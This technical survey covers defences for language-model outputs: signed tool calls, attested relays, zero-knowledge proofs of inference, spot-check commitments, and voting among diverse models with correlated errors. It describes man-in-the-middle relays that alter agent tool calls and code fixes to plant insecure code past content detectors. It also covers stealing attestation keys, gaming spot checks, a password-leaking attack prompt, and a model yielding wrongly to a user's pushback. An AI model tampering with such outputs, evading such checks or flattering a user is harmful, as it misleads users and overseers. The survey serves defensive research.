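`{"to": "Ann", "amount": 50}`

A relay that reads this and writes it out again may produce

`{"amount":50,"to":"Ann"}`

The tool would treat both versions the same way, but their bytes differ, so their hashes differ. If the gateway had signed the raw bytes, the shim would reject the honest relay's version. A standard form can, for example, put the fields in alphabetical order and remove the spaces, so both versions become identical. If a relay changes 50 to 500, the standard form also changes and the signature no longer matches.

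Luo and colleagues compared choices of what to sign, using 439 pairs of original and altered answers. Signing the model's explanatory text as well as its tool calls caused false rejections whenever a relay reformatted the text. When the signature left out the fields that the agent acts on, it detected no tampering.

In sign-c, a relay can still edit the prose, so someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose gets no protection. Agents that run code contained in ordinary text would also need a signature that covers that text. A provider could sign the exact text of a plain chat answer if relays stopped reformatting it.

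### When the signature is missing

A relay that can't forge a signature can still delete it. If the shim accepted unsigned answers, the relay could edit the tool call and remove the signature, and the user might assume that the provider doesn't sign its answers. If the relay supplied the public key, it could substitute its own key and sign the edited answer itself.

The shim therefore has to know in advance which providers sign and what their public keys are. Storing this information ahead of time is called *pinning*. The shim can fetch it directly from the provider's website over a connection that avoids the relay. If all traffic has to go through the relay, the developers can build the keys into the shim and sign the shim itself. Web browsers similarly have a built-in list of sites that they will visit only over an encrypted connection.

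Once a key is pinned, the shim treats a missing signature like an invalid one and rejects the answer. The relay can still block all traffic, but the user will notice. This protection assumes that the user got the shim from a trustworthy source, since a relay operator who also distributes the shim can put a false key in it.

Like a parity bit, the signature can't recover the original tool call.

### sign-c and content detectors

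Luo and colleagues first measured how much harm a relay could do by tampering with a model's output undetected. On real bugs in the web framework Django, their relay changed the model's fix and adjusted the explanation to match. The share of fixes that failed a hidden security test rose from 10.5% to 69.0%, while the share that passed the public tests fell only from 58.1% to 51.7%. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the relay defeated the security test in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing", which can't be right if barely half of the fixes passed those tests. The claim is better supported on APPS, a larger set of programming problems, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests were less secure.

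The team then replayed 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django fixes through several detectors, allowing each a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Check | Altered APPS solutions caught | Altered Django fixes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (flags text that a language model finds improbable) | 30% | 9% |
| Classifier for hidden instructions | 2% | 9% |
| Filter on tool names | 0% | 0% |
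| Policy rules on the tool call's contents | 0% | 0% |
| sign-c | 100% | 100% |

The content detectors did badly because the altered code was valid and plausible. A detector that flagged answers at random would have caught 5%. Anomaly screening achieved 89% in the 428-relay study, where the changes were cruder and contained risky commands that stood out.

sign-c accepted no tampered response and rejected no honest one. The second result is less certain than the first. The team counted 694 honest responses in its main test, which is compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%, and the relay software only reordered fields and changed spacing. Relays that translate between providers' formats, or reassemble an answer that arrives in pieces, might cause false rejections.

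The median added delay was 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds that the model typically took to respond. For an answer that takes half a second, it would still be only about 0.6%. The signatures came from the team's own gateway, connected to the open-source relay program new-api. A provider's gateway would do the same calculation, but nobody has yet tested sign-c at a provider's scale.

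Luo and colleagues also tried the two-sample test of Gao and colleagues, which compares many answers with a reference. It flagged 54.2% of the tampered runs at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. They present this as a failure of statistical auditing, but it seems more like a partial success, because the tampering was often detectable across many answers. However, the test can't stop a particular tool call before the agent runs it.

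### Which providers sign

No major provider appears to sign tool calls in a way that users can check. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised on 2 October 2026, repeats that finding without adding an exception.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI companies offer, credits two of four vendors with signing tool calls or the reasoning behind them, but its definition doesn't require that an outsider be able to check the signature. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its own API can recognize them when the user's software sends them back in a later request. This protects Anthropic's service from forged reasoning but doesn't let the user check a tool call. OpenAI can make tool calls follow a strict structure, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps logs, but neither feature signs the call.

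Providers could add signatures fairly easily. Luo and colleagues suggest putting one in a response header, an extra line of information that existing software would ignore, and publishing the public key on the provider's website.

### A valid signature on a wrong answer

A signer computes a signature from whatever data it has at that moment, so the signature will be valid even if the data are already wrong.

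*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) demonstrates this with a group of AI agents. One agent turns a task into a list of requirements, signs the list and hands it to the others. When the experimenters altered the list before signing, all 129 signed lists passed verification. When they changed a single byte after signing, all 900 altered lists failed. So did all 600 lists signed with another agent's key. Switching to a different signature method did not change the verdicts.

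A model provider's signing gateway would have signed the degraded answers along with the good ones during Anthropic's routing error in August 2025. It would also sign the output of a faulty GPU or a secretly quantized model. The signature would at least stop a dishonest provider from later denying that it had sent the answer, and a customer could show the signed answer to a third party who replays it.

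Detecting errors that happen before signing requires evidence about the computation itself. *Attestation*, a statement signed by hardware, can show which program ran. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a computation used particular weights and followed a particular definition, without revealing the weights. The table compares the three mechanisms, assuming that each covers the complete answer.

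| What goes wrong | Provider's signature | Attested model server | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relay edits the answer | Caught | Caught, if the user's encrypted connection ends inside the protected hardware | Caught |
| The provider loads quantized weights | Missed | Caught, if the attestation covers the weights | Caught, if the provider committed to the right weights |
| A GPU returns a wrong number | Missed | Missed | Caught |
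| The serving software has a bug | Missed | Missed, if the approved program contains the bug | Caught, unless the definition used for the proof has the same bug |
| The model gives a faithful but false answer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### An attested relay

Attestation relies on an *enclave*, a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip computes a *measurement*, a hash of the program loaded into the enclave. It then signs a statement containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user's software can check the signature and compare the measurement with that of a program it trusts.

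The statement also includes a fresh random number from the user, so the operator can't reuse an old statement. It includes the enclave's encryption key because otherwise an operator could show the user a genuine attestation and then receive the traffic in a different, unprotected program.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a relay built on attested hardware. Only the code that carries requests and answers runs in the enclave. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside. The user's software verifies the enclave before sending any text, and the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so the relay's operator never holds the answer in readable form. The attested program also fixes which providers the enclave may contact, so the operator can't pass the text on to another relay.

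The team tried the four kinds of attack described in the 428-relay study. All four worked against an ordinary relay and failed against AEGIS, which added about 6 milliseconds per request. Unlike sign-c, AEGIS needs no cooperation from the provider. It protects prose as well as tool calls, and it hides passwords in the user's request from the operator, which a signature on the answer cannot do. The operator can still see each message's length, timing and token count.

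A relay operator who wants to tamper with answers won't install AEGIS. It helps when users refuse to use relays that can't show the right measurement.

The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program does what it should. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that measurement. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. In a small trial, they planted ten violations in the code and asked two AI coding agents to audit it. One agent found all ten, but the other missed two, which is a concern if a single violation could expose every request.

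### Attacks on attestation

Attestation also depends on secrets stored in the hardware staying secret. Programs outside an enclave can't read its memory directly, but they can sometimes infer the contents from *side channels* such as timing or traces left in shared parts of the processor. Someone with physical access has more options, such as attaching a probe to the wires that carry data to memory.

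The most damaging attacks steal the key that signs attestations. Foreshadow extracted such keys from Intel processors in 2018 by exploiting the way processors carry out instructions ahead of time. In 2025, TEE.fail extracted them from newer Intel servers using a cheap device attached to the memory. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false statement that an approved program is running. The user's check would then pass on an ordinary machine where the operator can read and edit everything.

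Manufacturers can revoke a key once they know it has been stolen, and updates can close some side channels. Physical attacks are harder to rule out because the person under suspicion may own the machine. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks and side channels from their security claims. Renting the hardware from a large cloud company helps somewhat, since the relay's operator then has no physical access, but the user has to trust the cloud company instead.

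When an enclave saves data to disk, the operator can later restore an older copy. That copy is genuine and correctly encrypted, so the program needs some other way to tell that a newer version existed.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted hardware. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output, it then supplies a proof that these weights produce that output from the given input. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a passing proof for any other output, whether the error comes from cheating or a faulty chip.

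*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer. For each layer, the provider commits to the inputs and outputs and proves that the layer's weights turn those inputs into those outputs. The verifier checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. The provider can prove all the layers in parallel because each proof needs only its own layer's values.

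Functions such as softmax are awkward to prove because these proofs work with additions and multiplications. NanoZK replaces them with tables of 65,536 precomputed values, and the proof shows that the provider looked up the right entry. In Wang's tests, the tables changed the models' perplexity by less than 0.0001.

The computation required is still enormous. A *block* is one attention step and the feed-forward step that follows it. Its width is the length of the list of numbers representing each token.

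| Width | Time to prove attention | Time to verify attention | Time to prove a full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 s | 0.013 s | 6.1 s |
| 64 | 22.0 s | 0.37 s | 39.5 s |
| 128 | 92.9 s | 1.7 s | 94.2 s |
| 256 | 184.3 s | 3.4 s | Ran out of memory (64 GB) |
| 768 | about 25 s (projected, on a GPU) | Not reported | about 68 s (projected, on a GPU) |

The last row is for the width of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 blocks. Proving one pass through it would take about 14 minutes, or about two minutes with 12 GPUs in parallel. Wang estimated these times from smaller tests on an ordinary processor and an assumption about how much faster a GPU would be. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models that people now use, has about 65 times as many parameters.

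The proofs are small, at about 83 kilobytes for all 12 layers. Checking them may take longer than the 22 milliseconds highlighted in the paper's summary, because that figure is for the feed-forward step. Verifying attention already took 3.4 seconds at a width of 256.

According to Wang, earlier systems took about an hour to produce a proof for models of this kind on an ordinary processor or a data-centre GPU. NanoZK is currently too slow for conversation and is intended for uses that can wait minutes for a proof, such as medical or legal decisions and audits of a random sample of answers.

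A valid proof also has limits. NanoZK's proof ends at the logits, so the choice of each token needs a separate check. The proof uses whole-number arithmetic and tables where GPUs use floating point, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the token the provider sent may differ from the one the proof supports. A provider who commits to a quantized copy of the model can also produce a valid proof that it used that copy, so someone who has the right weights, such as the model's developer, has to confirm that the commitment matches them.

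### Commitments with spot checks

Another approach requires much less computation because the provider commits to the whole computation but the verifier checks only parts of it. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) has the provider commit to the model's activations while the model answers. The verifier then asks the provider to reveal the values at certain layers and positions, with a short proof that they match the commitment. The provider can't change the committed values afterwards, and the verifier needs neither a GPU nor a second run of the model.

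Making the commitment involves fitting a polynomial through the activations, which is slow if they form one long list. Baser and colleagues arrange them in a grid and use a polynomial with several variables. For 4,096 values, using a two-dimensional grid instead of a list cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. On LLaMA2, the whole scheme added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification took 0.12% of the time needed to generate the answer.

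The scheme's low overhead comes with a much weaker guarantee than NanoZK's. A provider has practically no way to reveal a value that differs from the one it committed to, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish where the value came from. A provider could run a cheaper model, commit to that model's activations and reveal them truthfully. Detection is probabilistic because it depends on which layers the verifier examines and how it compares them with the specified model. The scheme chooses the layers that seem to influence the output most, which improved its resistance to targeted attacks by up to 48% over the best earlier method. A provider who can predict which layers will be examined could concentrate its changes in the others.

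## Comparing answers from different models

Signatures, attestation and proofs can show that the user received the intended model's output, but that output can still be false. Running another copy of the model rarely exposes the mistake, because the copy has the same flaw. A different model may give a different answer, and if the question has only one right answer, at least one of the models must be wrong.

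Safety engineers call this approach *diverse redundancy*. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) defines it as using two or more systems for the same function, with enough differences to make a common cause of failure less likely. In the safety patterns that *SafeDSE* (2026) lists, identical copies protect against random hardware faults, which usually affect one copy at a time, but only diversity protects against systematic faults such as a design error.

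The classic method for ordinary software is *N-version programming*. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system runs them all and takes a vote on their outputs. Paying several teams was expensive, but *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents can now write many versions cheaply. Its experiments use 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language.

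### Two models as an alarm, three as an answer

Suppose two models answer questions with four options. Each is wrong 10% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is a generous assumption.

| Outcome | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 81% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0.67% |
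| Both wrong, with the same answer | 0.33% |

The two models disagree on about 18.7% of questions. If a user accepts the first model's answer only when the second agrees, 0.41% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% without the check. However, when the two disagree, the first model is right 48% of the time.

Comparing answers offers less protection on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong models always give the same answer. Both models then give the wrong answer in 1% of cases, and 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong.

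Two models can't settle a disagreement, but three can vote. On a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong if two or three of the models are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

With five models, the error rate is 0.86%. Going from one model to three cuts the error rate by 7.2 percentage points, while going from three to five cuts it by only 1.9. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* that using more than three copies often brings little gain for the cost. On the four-option questions, three models produce a right majority 97.2% of the time, a wrong majority 1.0% and no majority 1.8%.

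Voting helps only if the individual models are good enough. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) applies the Condorcet jury theorem to groups of language models. Under this theorem, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows if the members err independently and each is right more than half the time. If three models erred independently and each were wrong on 60% of yes-or-no questions, their majority answer would be wrong on about 65%.

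### Comparing what a car sees

Two correct outputs from different models are rarely identical, so someone has to define what counts as agreement. A program can compare multiple-choice answers by matching the labels, but images and free text need a looser rule.

*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) described a way to catch errors in safety-critical AI systems, such as those that recognize objects with a camera. Conventional designs run two or three copies of a program and treat any bit-level difference between their outputs as an error. The paper proposed altering the input slightly for each run, for example by adding a little random noise, and comparing the meaning of the results. This was meant to detect some of the model's own mistakes as well as hardware faults. BSC's *Safexplain DIVRED* tool implements the idea for images and video.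 However, if one model processes every altered image, an object that it never recognizes will be missing from every result.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer surrounding an AI component with simpler, conventionally tested guards to trusting it, because its inner workings are too opaque to justify the confidence that critical systems need. This is hard to do for driving, because a guard that must know where the other cars are usually needs AI to see them. They therefore recommend diversity among the components that perceive the road.

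More recent work on driving compares different detectors as well as different camera views. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used models that draw a labelled box around each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and the area their boxes share is at least half the total area they cover. Two 10 × 10 boxes offset sideways by 2 units share 80 of the 120 square units they cover, or 67%, so they match. If they are offset by 4 units, they share 60 of 140, or 43%, and the system counts one car as two objects.

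A system that runs several object detectors can keep every detection, only those made by at least half of the detectors, or only unanimous ones. Keeping every detection leads to fewer missed objects but more false detections, and requiring unanimity does the reverse. Nagao and Machida measured how often at least one run was right and how often all were, to separate the choice of detectors from the choice of rule. They used images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections.

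| Setup | At least one run right | Every run right |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| One model, five cameras | 90.3% | 68.7% |
| Five models, one camera | 95.6% | 62.8% |

No voting rule can recover an object that every run got wrong, so the middle column is an upper limit on what voting can achieve. Actual votes did much worse, since a voting rule can't determine which detector is right. Nagao and Machida also scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1. When they added models one at a time, the best score was 0.609, from four models and a rule that at least half must agree. This was only 0.021 higher than the best single model's score of 0.588. Adding cameras lowered the score from 0.522 to 0.387 or less, partly because the side cameras were judged on objects visible from the centre.

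### Running programs on the same inputs

Programs are easier to compare because a computer can run them. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, have a model write several programs for one task and run them on the same inputs. If two programs return different results and only one result can be right, at least one program is wrong. The chance of a disagreement therefore can't exceed the sum of the two programs' chances of being wrong:

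disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate.

If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 5%. Low disagreement doesn't imply a low error rate, because programs that always agree may all be wrong.

With ten programs per task, the method detected 69% of the tasks with errors on one benchmark and 66% on another, without false positives. Using five times as many programs raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. All the programs for a task came from the same model and differed only through random sampling, so the method would miss an error that the model made every time.

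Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, give an example of a mistake that one model repeated across several programs. The task is to remove numbers from the end of a list until the removed ones include every number from 1 to k, and to count the removals. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 and k = 2, the program has to remove 2, 4, 5 and 1, so the answer is 4. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but all counted only the numbers from 1 to k, which gives 2 for this list. Another model, GLM4-9B, made a different mistake by counting positions from the front. Comparing the two models' programs exposed the problem, but voting could not have produced a correct solution because neither model had written one.

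Wei and colleagues then measured how often this happened on easy programming problems where at least three of six programs were wrong. When one model wrote all six programs, at least five behaved identically in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When each model wrote three, this fell to 6%. Part of the drop is expected, because any group of five must then include programs from both models.

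The guarantee against false positives holds only if the specification covers every case. If it doesn't define how to handle an empty list, for example, two correct programs may handle it differently. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) points out that a strict vote can then fail, since there may be no two programs that match on every test. Its method picks the program with the fewest total disagreements with the others. Suppose A and B differ on one test, A and C on five, and B and C on six. The totals are 6 for A, 7 for B and 11 for C, so the method picks A.

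### Comparing meaning

For ordinary text, another model usually estimates how similar two answers are in meaning. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) calculate the average similarity among a model's own repeated answers and the average similarity between its answers and those of other models, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The gap between the two averages is the warning signal.

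Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, so its similarity to itself is 1, but its average similarity to the other models is 0.4. The gap of 0.6 suggests a confident mistake, which the model's consistency alone would not reveal. If the other models were near-copies of the first, the gap would be close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong, so Hamidieh and colleagues used five models of similar size from different vendors. The gap separated right answers from wrong ones best when the model was most consistent, and it was most informative on tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

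A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run it over the finished text, as in replay, but with a different model in place of the trusted copy. The score is the perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the second model gives to token t. If four tokens get probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the score is 3.4. If all four get 0.9, it is 1.1. In one example, a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability.

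The table shows how well three methods separate wrong answers from right ones.

| Method | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, trivia | AUC, maths | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the answer | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 | One pass |
| A second model writes its own answer | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 | One full answer |
| The first model answers ten times | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 | Ten full answers, plus comparison of their meaning |

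The 0.898 for maths is less impressive than it looks. These averages cover only pairs in which one model was clearly more accurate. In some of the maths pairs, a model that solved 90% of the problems checked one that solved 24% or 37%, so a user with access to the better model could have used its answers instead.

Using one model to score another's answer also fails if both models lack the same knowledge. When Qwen 7B scored Mistral 7B's trivia answers, the AUC was 0.42, worse than chance. A correct answer can also get a low score because the scoring model assigns a low probability to its wording.

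### Letting checkers vote on one answer

Comparing answers is difficult when a request has thousands of acceptable answers. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) avoids this problem with *repeated checking with regeneration*. One model writes an answer, and n checkers judge it separately. If at least k approve, the user receives it. Otherwise the model writes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

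If each checker approves an answer with probability a, the chance that the answer passes is

P(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of answers that are bad before checking, and let checkers approve bad answers with probability a_b and good ones with probability a_g. The share of bad answers among those that pass is then

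bP(a_b) / (bP(a_b) + (1 − b)P(a_g)).

Watts and Sokol ran two trials with six checkers. In the first, a user wrongly insisted that the model's solution to a maths problem was incorrect, and the model then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With checking, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, and the process cost 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked answer. In the second, an attack prompt made a customer-service bot reveal a password in 22% of test responses. Checking reduced this to 3.2%, and only one of the 137 rejected responses was sound.

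The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its numbers fit a threshold of three. In the maths trial, checkers approved 20.6% of wrong answers and 72.9% of right ones. With these rates, the formula predicts 15.5% bad answers for three approvals, which is the prediction the paper reports, and 3.7% for four. In the password trial, the formula predicts 2.2% for three approvals, which again matches the paper, and 0.35% for four. The trials probably required only three approvals, so a stricter threshold might have worked better, at a higher cost.

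Watts and Sokol prove that, with suitable thresholds, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checks rises, provided that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. If that answer is unsafe, adding checkers and raising the threshold makes it more likely to win. The paper extrapolates to one failure in a trillion at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. That seems far too confident, since the estimates come from at most 100 responses to one prompt per task, which can't rule out a rare bad answer that the checkers would approve. The checkers in each trial were also copies of one model, so they could all miss the same errors, although the method allows different models.

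### Cost and false alarms

Asking a second model of similar size for a full answer roughly doubles the computation, and a vote among three models triples it. Some designs use less by running additional models only when needed. Wei and colleagues start with small models and pass a problem to larger ones only if the small models' programs disagree. This used 64.9% less computation than drawing more samples from a single model, with similar results.

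A cheap second model raises more false alarms. If the second model in the four-option example were wrong 30% of the time, the two would disagree on 36% of questions, and the first model would be wrong in only a quarter of those cases. Open-ended tasks add more false alarms because two different outputs may both be valid. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore treats disagreement as a reason to look more closely and agreement as only weak evidence of correctness. In its tests, a wrong translation passed as correct until a second model, tried to save money, gave a different result.

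These false alarms make comparison between models a poor way to find rare corruption. Suppose again that 100 of 10 million answers are corrupted. Two sound models with the error rates in the first example would disagree in about 1.87 million cases even without corruption, so if every corrupted answer raised an alarm, only about one alarm in 18,700 would come from corruption. Some corrupted answers would raise no alarm, because the text can change while the conclusion stays right, as it usually did in the medical exam experiment by Napolean and colleagues.

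### When the comparison itself is wrong

The program that compares the answers, called the voter, can also make mistakes. Flad and colleagues warn that a single voter can make the whole system fail unless it checks itself or has a backup. Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. With a perfect voter, the system is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the voter reports the wrong result 1% of the time, the system's error rate rises to 3.7%. If the voter is wrong 10% of the time, the error rate is 12.2%, which is worse than using one model alone.

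A program that counts labels will rarely fail that often, but a language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing might. Suppose the judge in the two-model example is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. Alarms rise from 18.7% to 21.8% of questions, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.41% to 1.0%. More than half of those wrong answers get through because the judge missed a disagreement.

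## How correlated errors weaken redundant checks

If three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong on only 2.8%. But real models are trained on overlapping text and get many of the same questions wrong, and two servers running the same software share its bugs. Errors are *correlated* when they coincide more often than they would by chance.

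If two voters are each wrong with probability ε, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = (P − ε²) / (ε(1 − ε)),

where P is the probability that both are wrong. When ε is 10%, independent voters are both wrong on 1% of questions, which gives ρ = 0. Voters that always fail together are both wrong on 10% of questions, and ρ is 1. If both are wrong on 3.7% of questions, ρ is 0.3.

### The effective number of voters

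Voting works because individual errors average out. If N independent voters are each right with probability p, the share of right votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as voters join. Correlation adds a term for every pair of voters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the total:

variance = p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

A smaller group of independent voters would have the same variance. Its size is the *effective number* of voters:

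N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Fifteen voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 15/8, or about 1.9, independent voters. Adding more voters barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even at a modest correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as only about ten, according to *Odds Law* (2026). *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) had already derived this limit for groups of simple classifiers.

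*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to panels of language models that judge texts and finds that nine judges provide about two effective votes. Under the formula, this happens when their average correlation is about 0.44. The formula treats all pairs of judges as about equally correlated, so the paper compares it with a second estimate based on the full table of correlations. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the effective number is an exact ratio of variances only if the judges' errors have equal variance, so it is a rougher guide for a panel that mixes strong and weak judges.

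Two accurate judges will both approve right answers and reject wrong ones, so their verdicts correlate strongly even if their errors are unrelated. To avoid mistaking this agreement for shared errors, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculates the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. When all answers were pooled, two reasoning models seemed to give much more correlated judgments than the others, but the difference disappeared in the separate calculations.

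### Failures with a common cause

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is wrong. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the majority's error rate from the effective number by assuming that the vote share follows a bell curve. For voters with 10% error and ρ = 0.3, this approximation gives a group of unlimited size an error rate of 0.7%, which can be far too low.

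Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a model with a common cause. With probability ρ, a single event decides all the votes, so that either every voter is right or every voter is wrong. Otherwise the voters err independently. A share ρ of each voter's failures therefore strikes everyone at once, and the majority is wrong with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ)M,

where M is the error rate of an independent majority. For three voters with 10% error and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.028, or 5.0% instead of 2.8%. Adding voters shrinks only the second term, so no number of voters gets the error rate below 3%.

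In the formula for the effective number, ρ is a correlation that can be measured with enough graded answers, while in the common-cause model it is the share of failures that affect every voter. The two values are equal in the common-cause model, but a measured correlation of 0.3 can also arise in other ways, with very different results. Every row of this table except the first describes voters with a 10% error rate and a pairwise correlation of 0.3.

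| How the voters err | 3 voters | 15 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 30% of failures have a common cause | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 27% of questions are hard (each voter is wrong 37% of the time), the rest easy (never wrong) | 8.4% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 9.7% of questions are traps (each voter is wrong 60% of the time), the rest fairly easy (wrong 4.6% of the time) | 6.9% | 7.7% | 9.7% |

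When questions are merely hard, a large enough group still reaches the right answer, because each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. On traps, which a typical voter gets wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the result worse. According to *Odds Law*, the error rate of a very large group approaches the share of questions that are traps. Pairwise correlation limits that share but doesn't determine it. For 10% individual error and ρ = 0.3, a bound that Anchan and Sen derive puts the error rate of an infinitely large group between 0% and 14.4%. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) likewise warns against reading the effective number as a cap on the gain from voting, since that gain depends on how often wrong votes reach a majority.

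Some papers use ρ for another quantity. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. Their ρ is the correlation between these hidden scores. If ρ is 0.3 and each model is wrong 10% of the time, the correlation between the actual errors is only about 0.13. The error rate then can't fall below 1.0%, even with the best way of combining the answers. Anyone who puts one paper's correlation into another paper's formula can easily be off by a factor of three.

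### Separate teams, the same mistakes

N-version programming depends on separately written programs failing on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption on 27 versions of one program and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far too often for the assumption to hold. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shared failures to ambiguous specifications that different teams read in the same way, and to similar designs and habits of reasoning.

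Teams can make the same mistakes without ever communicating. An explanation by Eckhardt and Lee starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on a random input with probability

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what the joint failure rate would be if versions failed independently. The variance is positive whenever inputs differ in difficulty, which makes joint failures more common than that. For example, if half of all versions fail on the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest, each version fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in 40,000, but the true rate is one in 400.

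In July 2026 Pato Nogueira and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 12 language models. The models wrote programs for 224 competition problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then counted how often pairs of the remaining programs failed the same tests. If one program fails 4 of 20 tests and another fails 5, they would both fail the same test once on average if their failures were independent. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

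This comparison assumes that all tests are equally hard, which the team lists as a limitation. But it makes little difference to a vote whether the overlap comes from hard tests, the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee describe, or from similar programs.

A majority vote among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. The team then calculated how much voting would have raised reliability if the programs had failed independently, and measured what share of that gain voting achieved.

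| What the three programs had in common or varied | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and mixing prompts hardly helped. Even so, the best pair of models was slightly less reliable (0.97) than the best single model, GPT-OSS (0.98).

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that the same mistake can cause programs to fail on different inputs, so counting shared failures can miss a common cause. On one problem, about whether equal values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of checking where the values lay.

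### Language models that err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models guessed |
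|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

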